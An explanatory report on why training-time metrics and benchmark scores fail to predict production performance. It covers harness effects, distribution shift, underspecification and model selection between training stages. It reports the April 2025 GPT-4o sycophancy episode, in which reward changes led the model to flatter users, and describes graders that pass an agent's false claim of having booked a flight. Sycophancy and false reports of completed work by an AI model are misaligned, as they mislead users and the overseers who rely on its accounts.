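# Stale assumptions in deployed machine-learning systems: why training and benchmark scores stop predicting production performance

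## What a model's score takes for granted

Machine-learning models learn from past data, and people usually choose which model to deploy by its score on a test, such as the share of cases it gets right or its average error. The test uses particular data, particular software, and a particular rule for what counts as correct. Once deployed, the model runs on new data for months or years, often in different software. Its performance can fall well short of the test score, usually because some condition of the test does not hold in production.

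Jain reports in *Structured Error Analysis* (2026) that most telecom teams approve a model for predicting equipment failures on a single score, computed once on held-out data (records kept back from training). In Jain's example, the training records went through an offline clean-up that filled gaps and averaged equipment load over five minutes. The live collector treats missing samples differently and closes its five-minute window a few seconds early. Both pipelines produce a column with the same name, and no error message appears. Accuracy drops, but the model's approval still rests on the old score.

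A training-time metric is a number that developers compute while training or selecting a model, such as held-out accuracy, validation loss (the average error on held-out data) or reward (a quantity that some training methods try to increase). A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. Production is the live setting where real users or processes depend on the system. A stale assumption is a condition that held when someone measured a score but no longer holds, even though a decision still relies on it.

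A harness is the software around a language model that builds its prompts, runs its tools, manages its context (the text in front of the model at each step) and decides when it stops. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, formally defines a harness as three procedures: one selects what the model sees, another executes its actions and updates the state of the task, and a third ends the run. An agent is then the model and harness together. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, concludes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the two working together.

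### Four things behind one number

Write V(M, H, D, G) for the average score that model M earns when harness H runs it on inputs from distribution D under grading rule G. In symbols,

V(M, H, D, G) = E[G(τ, y)],

where the average runs over inputs x and their right answers y, drawn together from D, and τ is the full record of what M and H did with x. H includes the computing environment: the machine, the time limits, the network access. For a simple classifier with no tools, H shrinks to the code that prepares inputs and passes on outputs, which is where the telephone company's trouble lay.

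Other authors have written partial versions of this. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) treats a reported score as depending on the method, the benchmark, the evaluation protocol, the tuning procedure and the resources allowed. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write the score as B(M, H). They complain that people read the same number as a property of the model, the benchmark or the agent, when only the last reading is well defined. But even an agent has no score until somebody fixes the tasks (D) and the rule for marking them (G), both of which their notation includes in B.

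A model's score depends partly on the harness it runs in. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks, Zhang and colleagues report 45.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 under a standardized harness and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. The adapter that connects the harness to the benchmark also affects the score. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with the full one.

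A model's score also depends on the grading rule. An agent may end its session by saying that it has booked a flight. A rule that checks only this message would pass the agent even if the reservation didn't exist, while a rule that checks the airline's database would not. A grading rule can also make a score too low. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 failed as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that benefited the customer.

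*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks (2026)* documents an extreme case in which the score no longer depended on the model. The harness made the decisions that mattered, and the grader checked only the form of the answer. Seven models submitted byte-identical output, and a fabricated set of records scored as high as the correct one.

### What a deployment decision assumes

A test yields an estimate of V, since it uses a finite sample from D. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that together justify the estimate: the test data are independent of the model, so nobody trained on them; the cases are independent draws from one distribution; and there are enough of them. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy over the wider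 universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure and not on the second. Neither measures accuracy in production, where the questions may not resemble the benchmark's at all.

Let the subscript 0 mark the test and 1 mark production. A manager who deploys a model because it scored well assumes that

V(M, H₀, D₀, G₀) ≈ V(M, H₁, D₁, G₁).

Some decisions need less than this. A buyer who is choosing between two models needs only the better one to stay better. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount what happened when Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, by copying the original collection procedure. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their order held. Someone who had used ImageNet to pick a model would have picked well, and someone who had promised a client the published error rate would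 have broken the promise. (Order is less safe for agents, where a change of harness alone can reverse it.)

### Splitting the gap

When the two sides of the approximation differ, the difference splits into a sum. Change one argument at a time and record the score after each change:

V(M, H₀, D₀, G₀) − V(M, H₁, D₁, G₁)
= [V(M, H₀, D₀, G₀) − V(M, H₁, D₀, G₀)]
+ [V(M, H₁, D₀, G₀) − V(M, H₁, D₁, G₀)]
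+ [V(M, H₁, D₁, G₀) − V(M, H₁, D₁, G₁)].

The intermediate terms cancel, so the identity always holds. If the vendor has also replaced the model, a fourth bracket accounts for the change in M.

In an invented example, a company's customer-support assistant scores 0.80 on a test, but production differs from the test in three ways. The production harness trims long conversations to save money. Real customers send longer and messier messages than those in the test. The test accepted any reply that matched a reference answer, but the company counts a case as solved only if the customer does not write again within a week.

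| Conditions (invented figures) | Score | Drop at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything as in the test | 0.80 | – |
| Production harness | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| Production harness and inputs | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Production harness, inputs and grading | 0.66 | 0.04 |

The inputs look like the largest cause of the 0.14 gap because the company swapped them after the harness. Suppose it had swapped the inputs first and measured 0.77, then swapped the harness and reached the same 0.70. The inputs would then account for 0.03 and the harness for 0.07. The split changes with the order because the two parts interact. Changing only the harness lowers the score by 0.04, since trimming does little harm to short test conversations. Changing only the inputs lowers it by 0.03, since long conversations do little harm while the harness keeps all of the text. Changing both lowers it by 0.10, and the extra 0.03 comes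 from the interaction.

Such interactions appear in real tests. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific workflows, ran four models under both Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's harness, and found that neither harness helped consistently. The harness's effect varied with the model and the scientific field, so H interacted with both M and D.

One remedy is to average over every order. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) does this for changes in data, using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. In the invented example, leaving grading aside, the harness's share is (0.04 + 0.07)/2 = 0.055 and the inputs' share is 0.045. Averaging requires more measurements, because three parts with two settings each make eight combinations, and each further part doubles the number. The average is also not always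 the figure an engineer wants. If the company can restore the old harness but cannot change its customers, the useful figure is how much that repair alone would recover in production, which is 0.07 under the old grading rule.

### Three ways the inputs can change

The change from D₀ to D₁ can happen in several ways, because D covers both the inputs x and the right answers y. All of them are forms of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it now receives. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) gives the standard definitions.

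Covariate shift is a change in the inputs while the relation between input and answer stays put:

P₀(x) ≠ P₁(x), P₀(y | x) = P₁(y | x).

A bank's fraud detector was trained mostly on purchases in shops, but customers now buy mostly online. The mix of spending patterns has changed, although each pattern is as likely to indicate fraud as it was before.

Label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, is a change in how common each outcome is:

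P₀(y) ≠ P₁(y), P₀(x | y) = P₁(x | y).

In winter more of a doctor's patients have influenza, but its symptoms are the same as in summer. A model that learned the summer rate of influenza will miss cases in winter.

Concept shift changes the relation itself:

P₀(y | x) ≠ P₁(y | x), P₀(x) = P₁(x).

A burst of small purchases at midnight used to mean a stolen card, and now it usually means someone is buying extras in a game. The inputs look the same, but the right answer is different, so this is a change in D. If the bank decided to count a missed fraud as ten times worse than a false alarm, that would be a change in G.

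These definitions describe pure cases. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside the case where P(x) and P(y | x) both change, because they consider it rarer and too hard to solve. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, treat changes in both as normal, which seems closer to practice. Their example is a model trained on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. It is right 70% of the time in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland.

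To divide the nine points they apply the one-at-a-time swap inside D. There is a catch: nobody can compare the two states on kinds of people who live in only one of them. So they construct a shared population S, weighted towards people common in both. Let R₀(x) and R₁(x) be the error rates for people with characteristics x in West Virginia and Maryland, and let E₀, E₁ and E_S be averages over the two states' populations and the shared one. Then

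E₁[R₁] − E₀[R₀] = (E_S[R₀] − E₀[R₀]) + E_S[R₁ − R₀] + (E₁[R₁] − E_S[R₁]).

The first bracket is large if Maryland has more of the kinds of people on whom the model already did badly in West Virginia, and reweighting the old records may help. The middle term is concept shift, and correcting it requires new labels or new variables. The last bracket is large if the model does badly on kinds of people who are rare in West Virginia, and correcting that requires collecting data on them. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies (2024)* notes that economists have split disparities between groups in a similar way since 1973, using the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition.

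Different kinds of distribution shift can produce the same drop in performance, so the size of the drop is not enough to identify the kind. Zhang, Singh and colleagues consider a model that predicts y as φx, with squared error. In one case, y causes x and the mean of y changes from μ₁ to μ₂, which is label shift. In the other, x causes y and the mean of x changes from μ₁ to μ₂, which is covariate shift. The error changes by (1 − φ)²(μ₂² − μ₁²) in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing how the data are generated.

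### Where these ideas come from

The 2009 book *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, gave the field its name. It defined dataset shift as a difference in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs between training and use, and its opening example was a spam filter that takes a few years to build while spam changes. Terminology was still inconsistent in 2012, when Moreno-Torres and colleagues found six other names for the same idea. They also found one definition of covariate shift under which P(y | x) changes, although most authors used the term for cases where P(y | x) stays the same.

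*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), written by engineers at Google, warns about the software surrounding a model. It borrows Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor of technical debt, the long-term cost of moving quickly in software. It calls the debt of machine-learning systems hidden because it builds up at the level of the whole system, where a code review may not find it. The paper suggests that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% "glue" that moves data in and out of it. Its slogan is "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In one example, a shop switches to new product numbers but leaves the old ones in as a model input. A year later someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model breaks because it still relies on them for some products. The paper draws on engineering experience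 and reports no measurements.

### Never valid, or expired

A score can fail a decision in two ways that call for different repairs. Compare the test score with the production score at launch and the production score now:

V_test − V_now = (V_test − V_launch) + (V_launch − V_now).

If the gap was already there at launch, the score was never valid for that setting. The West Virginia figure, however recent, was never valid for Maryland, though it may have been valid for West Virginia. Jain gives another case, in which a team counts equipment as working if its decommissioning date is empty, but some failed devices never had a date entered. The model learns to treat those devices as working, so its survival estimates are too optimistic from the first day. Every metric looks fine because the test labels contain the same mistake.

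If the gap opened after launch, the score was valid when it was measured but has since gone out of date. In the most common case, which Sculley and colleagues describe, an engineer manually sets the threshold above which a filter marks an email as spam. The model is later updated on new data, and the old threshold no longer gives the trade-off the engineer wanted. Harnesses also go out of date. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up long tasks early as it neared its context limit, so engineers made the harness clear the context from time to time. Claude Opus 4.5 did not wrap up early, so the resets became unnecessary.

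A team can detect that a model's score has gone out of date by comparing live accuracy with its launch-day value. This comparison misses a score that was never valid, because live accuracy stays the same if nothing has changed since launch. Finding that fault requires a test under production conditions with correct labels, and a good result holds only for the date of the test.

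## Training-time metrics and why they can mislead

A held-out score can fail to predict production performance from the first day, even when the team computed it correctly on clean data. One cause is that the same training procedure could have produced many other models with the same score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls such a procedure underspecified.

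### One training procedure, many models

A training procedure is underspecified if it could return any of several models that behave differently from one another but whose average error on data like the training data is close to the lowest the procedure can achieve. The held-out test estimates this average error, so it gives no reason to prefer one of these models to another.

Chance then determines which member of F* training produces. Training a neural network starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order. A number called the random seed fixes these choices, and a different seed can lead to a different member of F*. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives an example in which most photographs of birds show nature in the background and most photographs of cars show a city. A model that recognises backgrounds will label nearly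 all of them correctly, and so will a model that recognises shapes. Held-out photographs from the same collection include almost no birds in streets, so both models score well. Their predictions start to differ when a city camera sends pictures of pigeons, which the model that recognises backgrounds will label as cars.

The same thing can happen in a model with two unknowns. In a standard epidemic model, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is how long they stay infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. If infections grow at 0.2 a day, the counts fit both a disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 days and one with β = 0.7 and D = 2 days. But the first disease peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with under 5%. When D'Amour and colleagues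 fitted such a model to simulated early data, the starting guess for D determined the forecast.

Underspecification differs from a more familiar failure, in which the training data favour the wrong rule. Doctors often draw in ink around skin lesions that they suspect are cancerous, and one image classifier came to rely on the ink. Any model that minimises error on such pictures will use the ink, so retraining with a new seed does not help. An underspecified training procedure instead produces models that fail in different ways, which a team can detect by retraining with several seeds and comparing the models on kinds of input missing from the held-out set.

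D'Amour and colleagues did this in several fields. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They then tested the copies on ImageNet pictures artificially damaged at the highest setting, and on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and places.

| Test | Mean accuracy of the 50 copies | Standard deviation across copies |
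|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet pictures | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

Accuracy varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones across copies of the classifier trained with different random seeds. For every kind of damage, the confidence interval for the correlation between accuracy on ordinary pictures and accuracy on damaged ones included zero, so ordinary accuracy did not reliably predict which copies would do well on damaged pictures. The spread was much smaller for changes in brightness and for ObjectNet, so the effect of the seed depends heavily on the type of change. A larger classifier, pre-trained on far more pictures, reached 86.2% accuracy on ImageNet, but its copies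 still varied by 1.9 percentage points on pictures with altered contrast, compared with 0.1 on ordinary pictures.

Another experiment used BERT, a language model from 2018. The researchers pre-trained it five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The 100 models agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then compared how similar each model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". They repeated this for other professions and correlated the differences with the share of women in each profession. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some models relied on gender much more than others. The rank correlation between a model's score on the task and its reliance on gender was only 0.21. On a related task, the random seed used in pre-training also affected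 this reliance, so a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model inherits the effects of a seed it didn't choose.

These models are small by the standards of 2026, and the experiments do not show how large the spread is in current ones. The experiments probably understate the spread even for the models they cover, because they changed little besides the seed. Encouragingly, a model may be able to use a better rule without losing held-out accuracy. One of the systems predicted kidney injury from hospital records, and its predictions changed when the researchers shifted the recorded time of day. A version trained without the time stamps did just as well on held-out patients, so the held-out score alone would not have given anyone a reason to build it.

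### Choosing a model between two stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages and often choose the best model from one stage to start the next. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it attempts problems itself, a program checks the attempts, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Separate teams often run the two stages, and the fine-tuning team hands over the model with the best benchmark score.

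In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether that model is the right one to hand over to reinforcement learning. They trained hundreds of models, starting from Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-base. For each fine-tuning recipe, they ran reinforcement learning at least four times and kept the best result, averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks. The work took more than a million GPU hours.

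The best model after fine-tuning was typically not the best after reinforcement learning. Mistral's fine-tuning score kept rising through four passes over the data, but its score after reinforcement learning levelled off beyond two passes. Repeated fine-tuning raised Qwen3's score well above the base model's but lowered its score after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the shortest worked solutions also brought quick gains but led to a worse result after reinforcement learning.

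A likely reason is that the intermediate score, called pass@1, measures how often a single attempt succeeds, while reinforcement learning needs at least one correct attempt to learn from. Take two invented models and 100 problems. Model A always solves 40 of the problems and never solves the other 60. Model B has a 30% chance on every problem. A has the better pass@1, 0.40 against 0.30, but further training has nothing to reinforce on 60 of its problems. Given 64 attempts at each problem, B will almost certainly solve all 100 at least once. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If c of n recorded attempts at a problem are correct, the estimate is

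pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

Kang and colleagues compared pass@1 with pass@64 and with the fine-tuned model's loss on validation examples, which rises when a model has trained on the same data too many times. The table shows the rank correlation between each prediction and the final result, where 1 means a perfect ordering.

| What varied in fine-tuning | Model | Pass@1 | Validation loss | Pass@64 |
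|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Which examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Which examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

A correlation of 0.75 for pass@1 would be enough to rule out the worst candidates, but it is a weak basis for choosing among the best. Validation loss also better predicted the size of the final score. For Llama3, it accounted for 88% of the variation in that score when the recipe varied, compared with 57% for pass@1. The table has blanks where each candidate learned from a different set of examples, because validation loss then also reflects differences between the examples and can't be compared across candidates. Qwen3 is missing because its final scores were too close together to rank. All of the evidence comes from mathematics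 and from one reinforcement-learning algorithm.

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) report what looks like the opposite result about loss. They trained more than 100 models with one or four billion parameters from scratch, using pre-training, further training on mathematical text, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The finished models' accuracy on reasoning tasks had close to zero correlation with their validation perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token (a word or part of a word). Accuracy correlated much more strongly with scores from a separate eight-billion-parameter reward model, which rates the quality of answers. Those correlations were roughly 0.62 to 0.84 on most tasks.

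The two results are compatible because the studies compared different sets of models at different stages of training. Kang and colleagues measured loss before reinforcement learning, among models trained on the same kind of examples, and used it to predict how much the next stage would achieve. Qi and colleagues measured perplexity after post-training, across models that had received different mixes of it. Reinforcement learning trains a model to reach correct answers in its own words, so the model can improve at the task without getting any better at predicting someone else's solution, and perplexity then stops tracking the ability the developer cares about.

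Qi and colleagues also tested the common shortcut of studying a partly trained model in place of a model from a shorter, completed run. They trained one model on a full run of 40 billion tokens and took another from a 160-billion-token run after its first 40 billion. The two scored almost the same on standard language benchmarks, at 49.4% and 49.1%. After identical fine-tuning, however, the finished model solved 18.0% of the easiest problems in a mathematics benchmark within 16 attempts, while the partly trained one solved 9.4%. The partly trained model had not gone through the final phase of training, in which the size of each update shrinks.

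### Where early numbers predict well

Other experiments found very regular relations between early numbers and later ones. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted benchmark accuracy from the amount of computation spent on pre-training. Their 130 experiments at Apple covered twelve benchmarks and models of up to 17 billion parameters. With a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, they found that

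−log Q = A / C^α,

where C is the training computation, Q is accuracy, and A and α are constants fitted to each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. If α were 0.3, for example, a model with Q = 0.50 would reach about 0.68 with 6.7 times the computation.

The researchers extrapolated no further than that multiple. They fitted the constants on smaller training runs and predicted the results of larger ones with an average error of two percentage points, ranging from half a point on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 points on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). They also tried the more common method of predicting loss from computation and then accuracy from loss. Loss and accuracy were closely related in these models, with R², the share of variation that a fitted curve accounts for, above 0.95. The two-step method's errors were still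 about three times as large, because mistakes in the first step carried over into the second.

Krajewski and colleagues state the conditions their law depends on. The mix of training data must stay fixed, since models trained only on general web text scored near chance on code and mathematics. Each benchmark has a minimum scale below which the fits are unreliable. The law also covers only pre-training, and later stages can change the scores. Because the law predicts a benchmark score, any defect in the benchmark carries over into the forecast.

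A different line of work asks whether accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on new data. The rebuilt ImageNet test, on which every model did worse but the order held, is one instance of a wider pattern. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and tested each on data like its training set and on data from elsewhere. Plotted against each other, the two accuracies fell close to a straight line:

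Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The linear fit had an R² of 0.996 for the rebuilt ImageNet and 0.984 for satellite pictures taken in later years. Training a model for longer or on more data moved it along the line rather than above it. The line usually lies below the one where the two accuracies are equal, so it predicts both that accuracy will drop and by how much.

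Some changes in the data break the pattern. In Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting breast cancer, the new data come from a hospital that was not in the training data and that stains and photographs its slides differently. Models that were 95% accurate on the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the spread. Miller and colleagues also found weaker relations for some kinds of artificial image damage, such as random noise. For wildlife photographs from new cameras, R² was 0.88 among pre-trained models and 0.54 among models trained from scratch, and the two groups followed different lines.

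Accuracy on new data can even fall as accuracy on familiar data rises. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found real datasets on which the models that did best on new data were less accurate on familiar data than some others. On such datasets, selecting models by their accuracy on familiar data will miss the ones that do best on new data.

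### What separates the two groups

Part of the disagreement comes from how much the compared models differ in quality. Miller and colleagues compared models that ranged from poor to excellent, and even a rough relation puts most pairs from such a wide range in the right order. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 differed by only about a tenth of a point, which is lost in the scatter around even a very good linear fit. A held-out score can therefore be a good guide to whether a new type of model beats an old one but nearly useless for choosing among closely matched finalists, where teams rely on it most.

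Loss can also become a poor guide to accuracy if the training changes after the loss is measured. Loss tracked accuracy closely in Apple's models, which shared a recipe and stopped at pre-training, but it stopped tracking accuracy in EvoLM's models, which had gone through fine-tuning on worked solutions and reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues found that even within a single stage, validation loss can mislead when the models being compared were trained on different examples.

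The hardest condition to check is the kind of change in the data. Cues that helped on the original ImageNet pictures still help on a rebuilt ImageNet. At a new hospital, some cues that worked before are no longer informative, and models differ in how much they depended on them. A held-out set from the old hospitals cannot reveal this, which is why Teney and colleagues, in their paper on underspecification, argue that accuracy on familiar data cannot be used to select models for new data without further assumptions. Scoring several candidate models on a few hundred labelled cases from the new setting would show roughly whether the old ranking holds.

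All of these studies used a fixed definition of a correct answer. Developers of a chat assistant also have to decide what makes a response good, and a training-time metric may leave out some of those qualities.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The company explained the episode in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

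During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's replies with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, and the weights on these signals shape the resulting model. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also combined changes to memory handling and the use of fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that the combination weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably added to the problem because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies. The company called this an early assessment. It published no experiment that removes one change at a time, so how much the thumbs signal contributed is unknown.

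Before the release, the model's results on offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. Sycophancy was not on their list of things to look for, and none of the tests required before release measured it, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The company weighed the testers' concerns against the positive results and released the model.

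The A/B test is the most instructive of these checks because, unlike a benchmark, it used real requests from users of the live product, so its inputs and harness matched production. But OpenAI says that its A/B tests look at signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies and patterns of usage, and none of these separates a helpful reply from a pleasing one. Thumbs ratings had also become part of the reward. A model trained to earn approval should do well on a test that counts approval, so the A/B test was a poor independent check on the new signal's effect. Replaying recent production conversations before release would have the same weakness unless someone graded the replies for sycophancy.

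Two older assumptions had also gone stale. The first was that the reward signals would limit sycophancy without anyone measuring it. That may have been reasonable for earlier versions, but it depended on a balance of signals that the update changed. The second was about how people used ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that people had begun to ask it for deeply personal advice, more than they had even a year before. Flattery does more harm in a conversation about someone's mental health than in one about a spreadsheet, so sycophancy, which had once looked like a matter of style, had become a safety problem.

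After release, OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. That night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even a few days exposed a very large number of people to the problem.

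OpenAI then said that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to block launches based on proxy measurements or testers' judgement even when A/B results look good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers before some releases and promised to announce small updates along with their known limitations. In its first post, the company attributed the fault to giving short-term feedback too much weight and said that it would revise how it collects and uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily. That would bring the reward closer to what users need, but long-term satisfaction takes months to observe, and a release decision usually cannot wait that long.

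## Choosing a model when the harness changes

A team choosing a model for an agent usually starts from published benchmark scores, which were measured in a different harness from the one the team will use. If changing the harness moves every model's score by the same amount, the top model on the benchmark is still the best choice. The team may choose the wrong model when the change helps or hurts one model much more than the others.

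### Where the harness affects a run

An agent works in a loop. The harness gives the model some text, the model replies, and the harness carries out any action in the reply and adds the result to the text for the next step. Zhang and colleagues point out that the harness affects the score at every stage: building the context, calling tools, parsing replies, retrying after errors, summarising a long history and stopping.

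*What Does a Harness Buy?* reports that the instructions and tool descriptions at the start of the context take up 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in the open-source harness OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple harness. The same instruction can also affect models differently. *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems*, which describes the Simple Strands Agent harness, reports that telling Claude models to make 50 or more tool calls helped by getting them to check things instead of reasoning at length. Gemini and Grok models often took the number literally and made empty calls to reach it.

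Tool calls go wrong when the harness does something other than what was intended. A common editing tool replaces one piece of text in a file with another. If the old text occurs in several places, a poorly designed harness replaces every occurrence, while a safer one changes nothing and requires the model to quote more of the surrounding text. Models also pick up habits in training. GPT models tend to edit files with the apply_patch command, and they do worse in a harness that lacks it.

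The harness has to parse the model's tool call before acting on it, and the call may be malformed. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench comes with four harnesses. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* notes that one of them ends the whole attempt if a tool call contains a formatting error, while another tolerates the error.

Either the harness or the model can retry a failed call. The seven identical submissions in the same paper came from a test of downloading records from an unreliable service, and all were correct because the harness handled retries, paging and duplicate records. When the models had to do this work and write out the records themselves, four still scored 1.00, but GPT-4o scored 0.40, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B scored zero. A team that tested these models in the first harness would see no reason to pay for a better model.

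A long run eventually fills the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. Claude Code and OpenCode automatically summarise the history, but mini-SWE-agent does not. With Qwen3.8-27B, mini-SWE-agent ran out of room in 11 of 45 attempts at hard programming tasks, while the other two harnesses lost at most one attempt each this way. The other harnesses failed most of those 11 tasks anyway, so running out of room mattered less than it might appear.

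A harness's rules for stopping can matter even more. The clearest case in *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) involves OpenHands, an open-source harness that ends a run when the model keeps repeating the same failing action. This rule ended 55 runs, only one of which scored above zero. In 48 of the 55, the model was Kimi K3, which kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. PI, a lighter harness, sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 runs hung on a final command that never returned. GPT-6 Astra sets its own time limits on most commands in PI, which probably helps explain why it does well there.

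### Splitting the variation in scores

Suppose that several models have each run in several harnesses, on the same tasks and under the same grading rule. Write B(M, H) for the score of model M in harness H. The variance of these scores splits exactly into three components:

Var(B) = Var_M(E_H[B]) + Var_H(E_M[B]) + interaction.

The first component is the variance of the models' average scores, with each average taken over all harnesses. The second is the variance of the harnesses' average scores, taken over all models. The interaction is the variance that remains because some models gain more than others from a given harness.

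Here is an invented example with two models and two harnesses.

| | Old harness | New harness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62 | 64 | 63 |
| Model B | 58 | 70 | 64 |
| Average | 60 | 67 | 63.5 |

Each model's average is 0.5 from the overall average of 63.5, so the model component of the variance is 0.5² = 0.25. Each harness's average is 3.5 from the overall average, so the harness component is 3.5² = 12.25. If the two effects only added up, A would score 63.5 − 0.5 − 3.5 = 59.5 in the old harness, but it scores 62, which is 2.5 higher. The other three scores also differ from their predictions by 2.5, so the interaction component is 2.5² = 6.25. The three components add up to 18.75, the variance of the four scores.

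A team that tests in the old harness will choose A, which leads there by 4 points, but B leads by 6 in the new harness. The harness component is large, but it raises both models' scores equally, so it doesn't contribute to the reversal. B is better by 1 point on average. The interaction favours A by 5 points in the old harness, giving A a lead of 5 − 1 = 4, and favours B by 5 in the new one, giving B a lead of 5 + 1 = 6.

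With two models and two harnesses, the models' ranking reverses between harnesses exactly when the interaction component is larger than the model component. A large harness effect is therefore not by itself a reason to doubt a ranking of models. But when two models are almost equally good on average, even a small interaction can determine which one ranks first in a given harness.

Li and colleagues found that the ranking of two models reversed when the harness changed, using 63 hard command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench 4 benchmark. In OpenHands, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In PI, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. The variance in these four scores, in squared percentage points, is about 31 from the model, 16 from the harness and 91 from their interaction. Each score comes from a single run, so Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could be luck, but luck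 can't explain the 24-task shift in the gap between the models from one harness to the other. Of the four harnesses that ran both models, these two gave the sharpest contrast, and GPT also led in the other two.

### How large harness effects can be

Zhang and colleagues argue that when models of similar ability work on long tasks, the harness often affects the score more than the model does. They tested this with three models, three harnesses and 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents try to fix real problems in open-source software. Each model attempted every task twice in each harness.

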